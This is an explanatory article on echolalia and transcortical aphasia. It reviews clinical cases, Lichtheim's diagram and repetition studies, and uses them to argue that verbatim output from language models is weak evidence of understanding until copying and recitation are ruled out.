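# Echolalia, transcortical aphasia and what verbatim output shows about understanding in language models

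## Repetition, comprehension and the question about language models

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. Some people with aphasia can repeat what others say while understanding little of it, and some of them repeat a question instead of answering it. Berthier, Torres-Prioris and López-Barroso (2017), in *Thinking on Treating Echolalia in Aphasia*, cite an exchange in which an examiner asked a multilingual patient "What time is it?" and the patient repeated the question in French, "Quelle heure est-il?" More often, patients repeat the words without translating them. In 1968, the neurologist Norman Geschwind and two colleagues described a patient who "generally repeated questions in a normal voice", according to the case notes that O'Sullivan, Brownsett and Copland (2019) quote in *Language and language disorders*.

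Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also reproduce text exactly. They can copy a paragraph that a user has pasted in, and they can recite passages from the text they were trained on. This raises the question of what exact reproduction shows about understanding. Neurologists have faced a version of that question since at least 1885, when Ludwig Lichtheim outlined a disorder in which a person understands neither speech nor writing but can still repeat words, read aloud, take dictation and copy words (Bando, Ugawa and Sugishita, 1986, *Mechanism of repetition in transcortical sensory aphasia*).

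### What the clinical tasks measure

Repetition means saying word for word what one has just heard or read. In *Clinical Methods* (1990), a handbook edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, the examiner asks the patient to repeat letters, numbers, words and sentences. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest starting with short words such as "cat" and working up to hard ones such as "unintelligible".

Speech therapists often include invented words in repetition tests. In theory, a person can repeat "cat" either by going from the sound to the meaning and then to the spoken word, or by turning the sound directly into speech. An invented word such as "blorf" has no meaning, so a person can repeat it only by the direct route. A patient who repeats "blorf" shows that the direct route works, and a patient who stumbles over "cat" may have trouble reaching the meaning of words rather than with repetition itself.

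Comprehension is the ability to use the meaning of words, for instance to identify what they name, follow an instruction or draw an inference. An examiner cannot observe this directly, so they ask for a response that depends on the meaning. *Clinical Methods* lists yes-or-no questions ("Do you feel well?"), requests to point to a body part or an object in the room, and commands such as "Touch your nose". Many examiners also lay out pictures, name one and ask the patient to point to it.

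Repeating an instruction earns no credit on these tasks. Someone who responds to "touch your nose" only by saying "touch your nose" has failed the comprehension test, even though the repetition is accurate. The same applies to written instructions. *Preserved repetition in thalamic afasia* (Nitrini, Lucato and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman who read the phrase "close your eyes" aloud but did not close them.

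The Western Aphasia Battery, a widely used set of tests, scores repetition and comprehension separately, each out of 10. The comprehension score is the total for yes-or-no questions (up to 60 points), recognising named items (up to 60) and following commands with several steps (up to 80), divided by 20. *Language as a Threat* (Torres-Prioris, López-Barroso and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman with severe aphasia who scored 9.2 for repetition and 2.1 for comprehension.

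Even a score of 2.1 may overstate how much a patient understands. Answering the yes-or-no questions at random would earn about 30 of the 60 points, which is worth 1.5 on the ten-point scale. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that therapists on acute wards often worry about the assumption that a patient's "yes" is reliable. Commands can understate comprehension, because they require a movement. A patient who confuses left and right, or who has a newly paralysed arm, may understand "touch your left ear" and still fail to do it. A single comprehension task is therefore weak evidence, so examiners look at several together.

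Echolalia is repeating another person's words, at once or after a delay, without being asked to, whereas in a repetition test the examiner asks for the repetition. The glossary in *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective* (McFayden, Kennison and Bowers, 2022) defines exact echolalia as a precise duplicate of what the person heard. Mitigated echolalia is an echo that the speaker changes in wording or intonation. A person can repeat well without being prone to echo, like the man in Bando and colleagues' report, who showed little echolalia. Echolalia also doesn't prove that a person has lost comprehension. *Barely Able to Speak, Can't Stop Echoing* (Berthier, Hoet and colleagues, 2021) describes two people who echoed a great deal and still scored 9 and 8.7 out of 10 for comprehension.

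### Types of aphasia

The traditional classification depends on whether speech is fluent, whether comprehension is good and whether repetition is good. If each property is either present or absent, there are eight combinations, and each has a name. The table follows the groupings in two reference works for clinicians, BMJ Best Practice and PsychDB.

| Type of aphasia | Speech | Comprehension | Repetition |
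|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | Good | Good |
| Conduction | Fluent | Fairly good | Poor |
| Transcortical sensory | Fluent, often without meaning | Poor | Good |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, often jargon | Poor | Poor |
| Transcortical motor | Not fluent | Fairly good | Good |
| Broca's | Not fluent | Fairly good | Poor |
| Mixed transcortical | Not fluent | Poor | Good |
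| Global | Not fluent | Poor | Poor |

A transcortical aphasia is one that spares repetition. In the sensory form, comprehension is poor. In the motor form, only spontaneous speech is poor, so a person may struggle to answer a question but, according to PsychDB, repeat long utterances without difficulty. In the mixed form, both comprehension and spontaneous speech are poor, and Torres-Prioris and colleagues point out that it differs from global aphasia only in that repetition is preserved. Berthier and colleagues reported in 2017 that transcortical aphasias make up between 4 and 20 percent of all aphasias.

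Conduction aphasia has the opposite profile to transcortical sensory aphasia, with fairly good comprehension but poor repetition. Together they form a double dissociation, meaning that each ability can be impaired while the other is largely preserved. Neuropsychologists value such pairs because they rule out explanations based on task difficulty alone. If understanding a sentence is harder than repeating it, damage to some general capacity might impair comprehension first, but that would not explain why people with conduction aphasia understand sentences fairly well and fail to repeat them.

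O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that most patients do not fit neatly into one type, and that comprehension problems also occur in types the table does not mark "poor". A person whose main difficulty is producing speech will often misunderstand a sentence such as "The boy that the girl is chasing is short", where word order doesn't help and only the grammar shows who is chasing whom. They advise clinicians to assess each element of language separately, describe what they find, and put less weight on the label.

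### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

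The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 and samples from these probabilities, it will produce the passage word for word about 60 percent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). At 0.9 per token, the figure drops to about half of one percent. A long exact match therefore requires near-certainty at almost every token and seldom happens by luck.

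The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. In the main phase of training, the developer takes a very large body of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Developers of chatbots then train the model further on example conversations and on tasks with graded answers. The finished model has no file of the training text to look up, so it has to reproduce any of that text from its parameters.

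The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question, any document the user has pasted in, and usually some instructions from the developer and the conversation so far. Unlike the training data, the prompt is present in full on every round, and the model can draw on it through attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a score for each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes along a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. When nearly all the weight falls on a single token, the head passes along mostly that token's information. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "the child paints a flower" and later the unfinished words "the child paints a". A head that puts its weight on the earlier "flower" supplies what the model needs to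 finish the copy, whether or not the model computes anything else about children or paint.

A large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and researchers can study them by ablation, which means switching off part of the model to see which abilities disappear. Ablation is the closest equivalent to a brain lesion, but it is much more controlled. The researcher chooses which part to switch off and can switch it back on, whereas the area damaged by a stroke depends on which blood vessels are affected.

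### Three kinds of match

A model asked to translate a French sentence might produce, letter for letter, the English translation on the examiner's answer sheet. This could happen in three quite different ways.

The English sentence may have been in the prompt, perhaps because the user pasted in a document with both languages side by side. In that case, reproducing it is copying. If the sentence was in the training data but not in the prompt, for instance because somebody had published the answer sheet on a website that the developer later collected, reproducing it is recitation. If it was in neither place, the model produced the same words as the human translator without access to that translation, which is agreement with an unseen reference.

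Copying, recitation and agreement with an unseen reference can all produce identical output, so telling them apart requires checking where the words could have come from. Anyone who has the prompt can easily check for copying. Checking for recitation is much harder because it requires searching the training data, which most developers keep private. A claim of agreement with an unseen reference requires both searches to find nothing, and it can be no more secure than those searches.

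Patients' speech offers rough counterparts to all three kinds. Repeating a sentence just heard resembles copying. Geschwind's patient also did something closer to recitation. When she heard "Ask me no questions", she sometimes replied "Tell me no lies", which she had known from long before and nobody in the room had just said. The third kind corresponds to giving the right answer to a new question.

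In practice, these categories are not sharply separated. A famous speech may appear in both the prompt and the training data, so a model that continues it correctly could be drawing on either. A search for exact strings will miss near-verbatim reproductions, which differ from their source by a few small edits. Very short answers can match by chance, as a patient's "yes" can.

Many tests of language models nevertheless rely on output-matching, which judges a system by whether its output exactly matches a reference text. The method is inexpensive and needs no human judge, but it gives the same score to an answer the model copied, one it recited and one it produced without having seen it before.

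### The argument from patients to models

Some people with brain damage can repeat sentences accurately but cannot use what the sentences mean, so accurate repetition alone does not establish comprehension. Language models can copy text from the prompt and recite text from training, and either process could produce verbatim output whether or not the model can use the text's meaning. Verbatim output is therefore weak evidence of understanding until someone has ruled out copying and recitation. Tasks that a model cannot pass just by reproducing text provide better evidence.

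## Transcortical aphasia: repeating speech without understanding it

### Lichtheim's diagram

In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke proposed that the brain stores the sounds of words in one centre and the movements for speaking them in another, and that a pathway connects the two. *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language* (2024) describes this as the first general theory of the neural basis of language. In *On Aphasia* (1885), Lichtheim added a centre for concepts.

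Smith (2002), in *Lecturer's Précis*, a teaching summary of Lichtheim's paper, reproduces the resulting diagram. A holds the sounds of words, M holds the movements of speech, and B (from the German *Begriff*, "concept") stands for meaning. The ear feeds into A, and M controls the mouth. Each thing a person does with a word follows its own path:

- Repeating it: ear → A → M → mouth
- Understanding it: ear → A → B
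- Using it to express a thought: B → M → mouth

Repetition does not pass through B, so a person whose links with B are damaged should still be able to repeat, as long as the link between A and M survives.

| Broken link | Repetition | Comprehension | Spontaneous speech | Type of aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Good | Poor | Fluent, with wrong words | Transcortical sensory |
| B to M | Good | Good | Sparse or absent | Transcortical motor |
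| A to B and B to M | Good | Poor | Sparse or absent | Mixed transcortical |
| A to M | Poor | Good | Fluent, with wrong words | Conduction |

Wernicke's *Recent Works on Aphasia*, a review that discusses Lichtheim's paper, uses the word "bell" to explain what the link from A to B does. A person's concept of a bell consists of linked memories of how bells sound, look and feel, and of how the fingers and eyes move when exploring one. Hearing "bell" first arouses the memory of the word's sound, which then arouses the memories of actual bells. If the link is broken, the person can still repeat "bell", but hearing the word no longer arouses those memories.

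Wernicke applied the scheme only to patients whose concepts were intact. Someone with a broken link from A to B should therefore still know what a bell is when they see one. He also thought that concepts drive speech partly through A, which keeps the choice of words accurate. This would explain why people with transcortical sensory aphasia talk fluently but often choose the wrong words.

Wernicke drew B as a single point in the brain only for simplicity, and Lichtheim split it into several connected centres in a later figure. Wernicke also coined the term "transcortical", but Bando and colleagues note that he doubted that typical cases of the sensory form existed.

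### Goldstein's isolated speech area

In 1917, the neurologist Kurt Goldstein argued that a person would echo speech without understanding it if the whole classical speech area survived but damage around it cut it off from the rest of the brain. This area surrounds the Sylvian fissure, a deep groove on the side of the brain, and is in the left hemisphere in most people. It includes Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe, Broca's area in the frontal lobe, and the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects them.

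In *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man*, Geschwind (1965) reasoned that such a patient understands nothing because heard words arouse no associations elsewhere in the brain, and says nothing original because the speech area receives nothing to put into words.

Geschwind's main evidence was a patient he described at length with Fred Quadfasel and J. M. Segarra in 1968. According to his earlier account, she was a 32-year-old woman with severe poisoning from illuminating gas, a household fuel that contained carbon monoxide. She survived for almost ten years but could do nothing for herself. Geschwind (1974) credited Quadfasel with finding her, studying her over many years and showing that she could still learn.

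She echoed songs and what people said to her. If someone gave her the first line of a song or proverb, she would complete it. Her pronunciation was normal, Whitaker writes in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization*, a conference paper that summarises the case. She also learned new songs from the radio, written after she fell ill, so she must have memorised them without, as far as anyone could tell, understanding any of the words.

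During those years she never showed any sign of understanding what people said. She did not start conversations or reply to questions. Geschwind wrote that she spontaneously said only expletives, while Whitaker also mentioned stock expressions such as greetings.

The autopsy largely fitted Goldstein's account. Wernicke's area, Broca's area and the arcuate fasciculus were intact but surrounded by a broad area of dead tissue. The region around the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, had also survived, and Geschwind thought this explained how she could learn songs. But Whitaker also lists damage deeper in the brain, in the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum. The matching speech areas in the right hemisphere had survived too, so the autopsy could not show which hemisphere she used to repeat speech.

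The conclusion that she understood nothing is also uncertain, because a person who can do nothing for herself may be unable to point to a picture or touch her nose on request even if she understands the request. The evidence therefore rests largely on her failure to answer questions or make remarks in almost ten years. Geschwind concluded in 1974 that comprehension is not a single ability, since she could complete common phrases and do some other tasks that required telling things apart, but failed at others. He compared her with patients who cannot answer questions or move an arm on command but respond very well to "sit down", "stand up" or "walk".

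### The mixed form after a stroke

Strokes can also damage the tissue around the speech area and spare the area itself. When a major artery narrows, the tissue at the edges of the region it supplies is the most likely to run short of blood.

This probably happened to a 58-year-old man described in *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* (2002), a letter to a neuropsychiatry journal. He suddenly stopped communicating. He was alert and tried to answer questions, but produced only short, quiet phrases that were hard to make out. He could not follow simple commands or name objects, yet he often automatically repeated what people said to him. A scan showed a stroke that had spared the speech area, and his left carotid artery was 95 to 98 percent blocked. One month after surgeons cleared the artery, he was still nearly mute and had impaired comprehension, but he could repeat whole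 sentences fluently and would unpredictably start parroting the examiner. Apart from his speech, he had only slight neurological signs, and the letter warns doctors to distinguish such echoing from psychosis and tic disorders.

Mixed transcortical aphasia is rare, although transcortical aphasias as a group are not. *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression of mixed transcortical aphasia* (López-Barroso, Paredes-Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) lists counts from earlier research. Doctors in Lausanne found 4 cases among 1,200 people with acute strokes, Benson found 2 among 444 patients, and another study found 4 among 208 Bengali speakers with aphasia after a stroke. Three other samples, totaling 728 patients with aphasia, contained none. The groups are not strictly comparable, but the mixed form makes up less than 2 percent of each. Most of what researchers know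 about it therefore comes from single cases and very small groups.

### Four patients and their recovery

López-Barroso and colleagues studied four right-handed Spanish speakers who had developed mixed transcortical aphasia after strokes damaged at least two places in the left hemisphere. Neurologists and speech therapists had first diagnosed them at the bedside. The researchers did full tests and brain scans 7 to 36 months after the strokes, by which time three of the four had improved to milder forms of aphasia.

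The patient who had not improved appears to be the woman described earlier, who scored far higher for repetition than for comprehension. Torres-Prioris and colleagues report that she was a professor of mathematics who had her stroke on the day she retired. She could repeat words almost perfectly, long or short, common or rare, and she could repeat new sentences as well as idioms. She also sang familiar songs unprompted, reproducing the lyrics and melody very well. Some comprehension tests were difficult to give her because she kept echoing and language tasks made her very anxious. She performed at an average level on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, so her difficulty with language was not part of a general loss of reasoning. This fits Wernicke's assumption that a person can lose the way from words to concepts without losing the concepts.

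The three who improved could again match spoken words to pictures, but two still had trouble understanding sentences. One scored 96.2 out of 100 on the Western Aphasia Battery, above the usual cut-off for aphasia, but still had difficulty telling a story. All four repeated words and sentences well at follow-up. The three who improved could repeat speech both before and after their comprehension changed a great deal. The comparison is approximate because nobody gave the patients the full set of tests in the first weeks.

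It is not clear why three recovered and one did not. Two of the three had about five hours of intensive language therapy a week, but the other improved without any. Two of the three had fairly small areas of damage, while one had a large area, as the former professor did. López-Barroso and colleagues suggest that this woman recovered better than the professor because she was 14 years younger.

These patients could echo because their ability to repeat was intact, but that does not explain why they echoed when nobody had asked them to. All four still echoed at times during comprehension tests, including those who had largely recovered. López-Barroso and colleagues suggest that the strokes had also weakened brain networks that normally suppress automatic responses. They gave two of the recovered patients a test that includes completing sentences with words that do not fit, and both did poorly.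 However, not every echo is a failure of control, since some serve a purpose in conversation.

### Routes for repetition

A person can repeat a word without recognising it, as everyone must with an invented word such as "blorf". Coslett, Roeltgen and colleagues (1987), in *Transcortical sensory aphasia*, call this the nonlexical process. The listener breaks the word into speech sounds, holds them briefly in memory and then pronounces them. In the lexical process, the listener recognises a familiar word and retrieves its stored form. This need not involve meaning, since a person might recognise "bell" as a familiar word without knowing what it names.

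Coslett and colleagues examined the spontaneous speech and reading of four people with transcortical sensory aphasia, and tested whether they noticed and corrected grammatical errors. They concluded that the disorder has two subtypes. In one, the lexical and nonlexical processes for repeating speech are both intact. In the other, the lexical process is disrupted and the patient repeats by the nonlexical process alone. A patient of each subtype could therefore repeat the same sentence equally well, although only the first would recognise its words.

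Anatomists distinguish two main pathways between the brain areas that process heard speech and those that prepare speech. The dorsal pathway arches over the Sylvian fissure and consists mainly of the arcuate fasciculus. The ventral pathway runs lower, through a thin layer of nerve fibres called the extreme capsule. According to López-Barroso and colleagues, people need the dorsal pathway to repeat unfamiliar strings of sounds, but they can use the ventral pathway for meaningful words and phrases. The division is not strict, and healthy people seem to use the pathways flexibly.

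In three of their patients, López-Barroso and colleagues traced these pathways with a scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres. They also recorded brain activity while the patients silently repeated words, and expressed the balance between the hemispheres as a number from 1 (entirely left) to −1 (entirely right). They could not do either with Patient 1 because she had a metal clip in her head, so they estimated the damage to her pathways from the position of her lesions.

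| Patient | Volume of damage | Aphasia at follow-up | Left dorsal pathway | Left ventral pathway | Balance of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132.2 ml | Anomic | Partly damaged | Partly damaged | Not measured |
| 2 | 170.5 ml | Mixed transcortical | Only the main segment found | Interrupted | −0.37 (right) |
| 3 | 46 ml | Anomic, with sparse spontaneous speech | None found | Found | 0.14 (both) |
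| 4 | 77.2 ml | Very mild | One segment and a few other fibres found | Found | 0.27 (left) |

All four patients had some damage within the speech area, so Goldstein's account of an intact area cut off from its surroundings cannot fully explain their repetition. Patients 3 and 4 had little or no traceable dorsal pathway on the left but could still repeat real words well. They had mild difficulty with invented words, as expected if they relied mainly on the ventral pathway for repetition. In Patient 2, the former professor, the ventral pathway was interrupted but the main part of the dorsal pathway was intact.

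The fibre scans may miss tracts that exist. The researchers could not find one of the ventral tracts in any patient, even in the undamaged right hemisphere, and they attribute this to the resolution of the scans.

### Which hemisphere does the repeating?

In 1911 the neurologist Erwin Niessl von Mayendorf set out two explanations for preserved repetition. The left speech area might survive and go on repeating after losing its connections to concepts. Or the right hemisphere might take over, repeating without comprehension because it has fewer connections to concepts. Autopsies gave him reason to consider the second explanation, because in some patients they had found the left speech area completely destroyed.

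Bando and colleagues tested this directly in a 65-year-old taxi driver with transcortical sensory aphasia. His spoken comprehension was so poor that he accepted the wrong name as his own and showed no reaction to absurd questions. He retained a little reading comprehension and could point to four out of six objects when shown their names in ideograms. On the Western Aphasia Battery, he scored 8 out of 10 for repetition and less than 1 for comprehension. He could also repeat eight nonsense syllables in a row, so he did not need to recognise words to repeat speech.

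The doctors gave him a Wada test, which disables one hemisphere for a few minutes by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies it. After the injection on the right, he stopped repeating digits and words for at least five minutes. After he recovered, they injected the left side, and he could immediately repeat four digits perfectly. He also repeated six digits and eight syllables. If his left hemisphere had been doing the repeating, the injection on the left should have stopped him.

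He could repeat well from an early stage, so Bando and colleagues suggest that his right hemisphere was unusually good at repetition even before the stroke. Most people with similar damage on the left cannot repeat nearly as well, which might explain why typical transcortical sensory aphasia is so rare.

In *Transcortical aphasia*, Berthier, Starkstein and colleagues (1991) studied 21 consecutive patients with acute transcortical aphasia. Damage within the speech area was about as common as damage outside it. In two patients with damage within the area, a barbiturate injection on the undamaged side abolished repetition. Another patient's stroke had spared the left speech area, so on Goldstein's account that area would be doing the repeating. But the patient's repetition deteriorated after a second stroke, in the right hemisphere. A surviving left speech area therefore doesn't prove that the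 left hemisphere is responsible for repetition.

Nitrini and colleagues defend the left-hemisphere explanation with the case of a woman who had a haemorrhage in the left thalamus. A scan showed that metabolism had fallen sharply across most of her left hemisphere, but less in part of the temporal lobe and around Broca's area. They propose that these areas kept working well enough for her to repeat. She could repeat only single words, short familiar phrases and four digits, which was less than the taxi driver could. The scan is also weaker evidence than a Wada test, because it shows which areas were still active but not whether she needed them to repeat.

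The scans by López-Barroso and colleagues suggest that the hemisphere that supports repetition varies between patients. Silent repetition produced more activity on the right in Patient 2, more on the left in Patient 4, and about the same on both sides in Patient 3. However, the researchers could not check whether patients were doing the task, and only Patient 2 still had mixed transcortical aphasia when scanned. The barbiturate tests are the strongest evidence, and they show that at least some patients need the right hemisphere to repeat speech, but they do not rule out that others use the left.

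### Conduction aphasia, the opposite pattern

In Lichtheim's diagram, conduction aphasia results when the link between A and M is broken but both links to B are intact. The patients Geschwind described in 1965 usually spoke in fluent phrases, but with many wrong sounds and roundabout expressions. In the most striking cases, comprehension was excellent. These patients could tell correct sentences from incorrect ones, and many could carry out spoken commands. Yet some could not repeat even the simplest words. A patient asked to repeat "president" might reply "I know who that is—Kennedy" and still be unable to say the word.

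Small grammatical words are especially difficult to repeat. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that this is why a common bedside test asks people to repeat "no ifs, ands or buts". Numbers are often easier. One of Geschwind's patients repeated "fifty-five per cent" as "fifty-five progum". Another said "seventy-five" for "three-quarters", which is wrong as a repetition but close in meaning.

Geschwind inferred from such errors that the patients were reaching words through their associations because the direct route was blocked. A number has few associations other than itself, so this indirect route often still produces the right answer. When Geschwind asked one patient to repeat his own surname, the patient first said his brothers' first names and his own, and only then the surname. If he had gone through the first names silently, the examiner would have heard an ordinary correct repetition.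 So a correct repetition can depend on what a person knows about a word, even though other patients can repeat the same word without understanding it.

*Dissociated repetition deficits in aphasia* (Berthier, Froudist Walsh and colleagues, 2013) describes a more systematic test of the role of meaning, in which the neuropsychologists McCarthy and Warrington compared two people with conduction aphasia and one with transcortical motor aphasia. Those with conduction aphasia repeated new sentences, such as "She went to buy some milk", better than stock phrases, such as "On top of the world". They also repeated three-word lists better when the words were related in meaning. The patient with transcortical motor aphasia showed the opposite pattern, doing better with stock phrases, which a person can repeat with little attention to meaning.

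Geschwind thought that damage to the arcuate fasciculus probably causes conduction aphasia, but such damage does not always impair repetition. Berthier and colleagues' 2013 study compared a man with mild conduction aphasia and a woman with transcortical motor aphasia, both of whom had damage to parts of the left arcuate fasciculus. The woman had well-developed pathways in her right hemisphere, while the man's right hemisphere lacked the main segment of the arcuate fasciculus. This may be why she repeated speech better, although two people are too few to establish it.

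Their overall repetition scores were also close, at 8.4 out of 10 for the woman and 8 for the man. His score was too high for the Western Aphasia Battery to classify him as having conduction aphasia, and his difficulty became clear only with long words, sentences, invented words, digits and lists. Mild cases like these show differences of degree, so the evidence for a double dissociation between repetition and comprehension comes from severe cases, such as the taxi driver who could repeat eight nonsense syllables but did not know his own name, and Geschwind's patients who could follow a command but not repeat a simple word.

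## What patients alter when they repeat a sentence

Many people who repeat speech without understanding it correct some of the speaker's mistakes and lose the speaker's tone of voice, whereas a recording would keep both. Berthier and colleagues noted in 2017 that these patients' repeated sentences can sound flat and unemotional. Healthy people, by contrast, often pick up another speaker's pace, intonation and accent without meaning to.

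### Correcting grammar and leaving nonsense alone

In *Repetition in the Transcortical Aphasias*, Davis, Foldi, Gardner and Zurif (1978) asked patients with transcortical aphasia to repeat flawed sentences. The patients repeated false sentences and sentences that combined words in impossible ways unchanged. But when a sentence contained a small grammatical error, they changed the error, usually to the correct form, without noticing.

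Whitaker had described a similar pattern in 1976 in an echolalic patient with dementia. The patient corrected errors in syntax and in the sounds and forms of words, but left nonsense unchanged.

The made-up sentences below illustrate each kind of error, along with the response an examiner would expect from these findings.

| What is wrong | Examiner says | Patient would probably say | Finding from |
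|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Milk is black." | "Milk is black." | Davis and colleagues |
| Impossible combination | "The chair drank the afternoon." | "The chair drank the afternoon." | Davis and colleagues |
| Small grammatical error | "The boys is playing outside." | "The boys are playing outside." | Davis and colleagues |
| Wrong sound | "Please close the dindow." | "Please close the window." | Whitaker |
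| Wrong form of a word | "She has two childs." | "She has two children." | Whitaker |
| Wrong syntax | "Where you are going?" | "Where are you going?" | Whitaker |
| Nonsense | "The spoon married Tuesday." | "The spoon married Tuesday." | Whitaker |

A patient who repeats "Milk is black" unchanged may still have understood it, since anyone asked to repeat the sentence would say the same. But a patient who changes "The boys is playing outside" to "The boys are playing outside" has done more than remember the sounds and pronounce them, because the original sentence does not contain the word "are".

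Diesfeldt (1986), in *A psycholinguistic study in a patient with echolalia*, found similar corrections in a Dutch-speaking woman with severe dementia and mixed transcortical aphasia. When he gave her sentences with a singular word where the grammar required a plural, or the reverse, she spontaneously corrected the pronoun, noun or verb. She also kept closely to acceptable Dutch nouns in repetition tasks. Her comprehension was extremely poor, but Diesfeldt concluded that she did not repeat "in a parrot-like fashion", and he compared her with Whitaker's patient.

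People can correct grammar without understanding what the words mean. An English speaker can turn "The blorfs is sleeping" into "The blorfs are sleeping" without any idea what a blorf is, because the "-s" marks the noun as plural. Someone who has lost the meaning of "boys" could correct "The boys is playing" in the same way. A correction of "The boy hurt herself" is harder to interpret, because knowing that "boy" goes with "himself" could reflect either some knowledge of what boys are or long experience of hearing the words together.

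A grammatical repair therefore doesn't prove comprehension, whether a patient or a language model is given the faulty sentence. It does show that knowledge of linguistic form still shapes what the patient says. An examiner who scores repetition word for word would count the repair as a mistake, even though it reveals more knowledge of the language than an exact copy of the faulty sentence would.

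### Patients who do not correct errors

Not everyone with mixed transcortical aphasia makes these corrections. *Mixed Transcortical Aphasia in Nonfamilial Dysphasic Dementia* (1988) describes a patient who could repeat speech but could not correct errors of grammar or meaning. The patient had a degenerative disease that affected the area around the left Sylvian fissure. The patient hardly echoed and, unlike Geschwind's patient, did not complete familiar phrases. Tests of reading, writing and spelling suggested widespread damage to the patient's knowledge of words.

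The report attributes this to nonlexical repetition. Someone who repeats "boys" without recognising it as a plural noun has no reason to change "is" to "are".

This patient could also reproduce the emotional tone of a sentence, which many others cannot. Of the patients described here, this one came closest to playing back a recording. One case can't establish how corrections work, but this one suggests that they depend on stored knowledge of words, which only some patients keep after losing the meanings.

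### How losing word meanings affects repetition

Although grammar can shape repetition without much help from meaning, losing the meaning of words can still make them harder to repeat. In *The impact of phonological or semantic impairment on delayed auditory repetition*, Jefferies, Crisp and Lambon Ralph (2006) compared two groups of patients. Six had semantic dementia, a degenerative disease in which people lose their knowledge of what words and objects are, while their grammar and processing of speech sounds remain largely intact. Strokes had left the other 12 with trouble processing speech sounds. These patients understood words better than the first group, although some also had milder difficulties with meaning.

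The experimenter said a word and the patient repeated it immediately. The patient then counted aloud or kept saying their own name for five seconds, which made it hard to rehearse the word silently, before trying to repeat the word again. The words varied in frequency (how common they are) and imageability (how easily a person can picture what they refer to). Patients also repeated invented words this way.

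The table shows the average percentage of correct repetitions, calculated from the patients' individual scores. It leaves out one stroke patient who could not do the delayed task.

| Items | Semantic dementia, immediate | Semantic dementia, delayed | Stroke, immediate | Stroke, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 92 | 88 | 97 | 73 |
| Rare words | 87 | 76 | 93 | 65 |
| Easy to picture | 90 | 85 | 97 | 83 |
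| Hard to picture | 88 | 75 | 94 | 59 |
| Invented words | 72 | 60 | 70 | 25 |

Immediate repetition needed little comprehension. One person with semantic dementia named only 4 of 30 pictures and matched only 18 of 30 spoken words to the right pictures, but immediately repeated 99 percent of the words.

Meaning mattered more after the delay. In semantic dementia, people usually lose the meanings of rare words first, and the delay reduced this group's accuracy more for rare words than for common ones. The stroke patients did much worse after the delay, especially with invented words and words that are hard to picture. Jefferies and colleagues explain both results by proposing that the memory of a word's sound fades within seconds and that knowing the word's meaning helps preserve it. In their account, people with semantic dementia have less of this support, while the stroke patients depend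 on it heavily because their memory for sounds is poor.

The people with semantic dementia also differed from one another. The one with the best comprehension repeated 94 percent of rare words after the delay, but only 35 percent of invented words of similar length. The one with the worst comprehension did better with invented words (69 percent) than with rare ones (46 percent). Across the six patients, those who understood more words showed a larger advantage for real words over invented ones, as one would expect if meaning helps people repeat.

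The evidence is weaker on some other points. Whether a word was easy to picture had no clear overall effect on the semantic dementia group in the main set of words, but it did in a second set. The two people with the poorest comprehension were also the worst at immediate repetition. Both scored below the normal range at telling similar-sounding invented words apart, so they may have had trouble with sounds as well as meanings. Jefferies and colleagues reply that losing word meanings can itself make such tasks harder.

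The mistakes fit the same explanation. After the delay, nearly all the errors by people with semantic dementia sounded like the target, as "sussex" sounds like "suffix". Three of the 11 stroke patients sometimes produced a word with a related meaning instead, such as "mouse" for "kitten". People with a rare disorder called deep dysphasia make these meaning-related errors even without a delay, and may say "horse" when asked to repeat "camel". Such an error is better evidence of comprehension than a correct repetition, because the person must have accessed some of the meaning of "camel" to say "horse".

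Jefferies and colleagues argue that repetition is a single process in which sound and meaning interact, rather than two separate routes. They cite a computer model by Foygel and Dell in which units for meanings, words and speech sounds activate one another. When the connections between words and meanings were set to zero, the model still repeated 96 percent of words correctly when it responded immediately, but it did worse after a delay. So even a theory in which meaning normally contributes to repetition allows almost perfect immediate repetition without it.

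McCarthy and Warrington (2001), in *Repeating without semantics*, reached a different conclusion after studying MNA, a woman with severe semantic dementia. She had only a few common words left and could not recognise common objects by sight, but she could repeat seven or eight digits in a row. When she repeated sentences, none of the semantic variables they tested affected her accuracy. When she repeated lists of words, she did no better with words she still knew than with words she had lost.

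MNA repeated sentences better when they used common words, and this held even for words outside her remaining vocabulary. Word frequency is therefore an imperfect measure of meaning. People have heard and said common words more often, so practice alone may bind their sounds together more strongly. McCarthy and Warrington concluded that the sounds of a word are bound together because they regularly occur together, independently of what the word means.

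This complicates the frequency results from Jefferies and colleagues, since practice could account for part of them. But they also cite several earlier studies in which people with semantic dementia had better recall for words they still understood than for words they no longer understood. MNA may have been unusual, or her memory for sounds may have been good enough that she didn't need help from meaning. Either way, losing a word's meaning affects repetition mainly when the task strains memory, and a patient who immediately repeats a single word may show no effect.

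### Echoes in another language

In 1931, Veyrac described a patient who responded to "What time is it?" by translating the question into French, "Quelle heure est-il?", instead of answering it. Her first language was English and her second was French. After a stroke, she could not speak or translate at will and gave no sign of understanding commands, but she accurately translated stock phrases without being asked. Neurologists call this involuntary behaviour compulsive translation.

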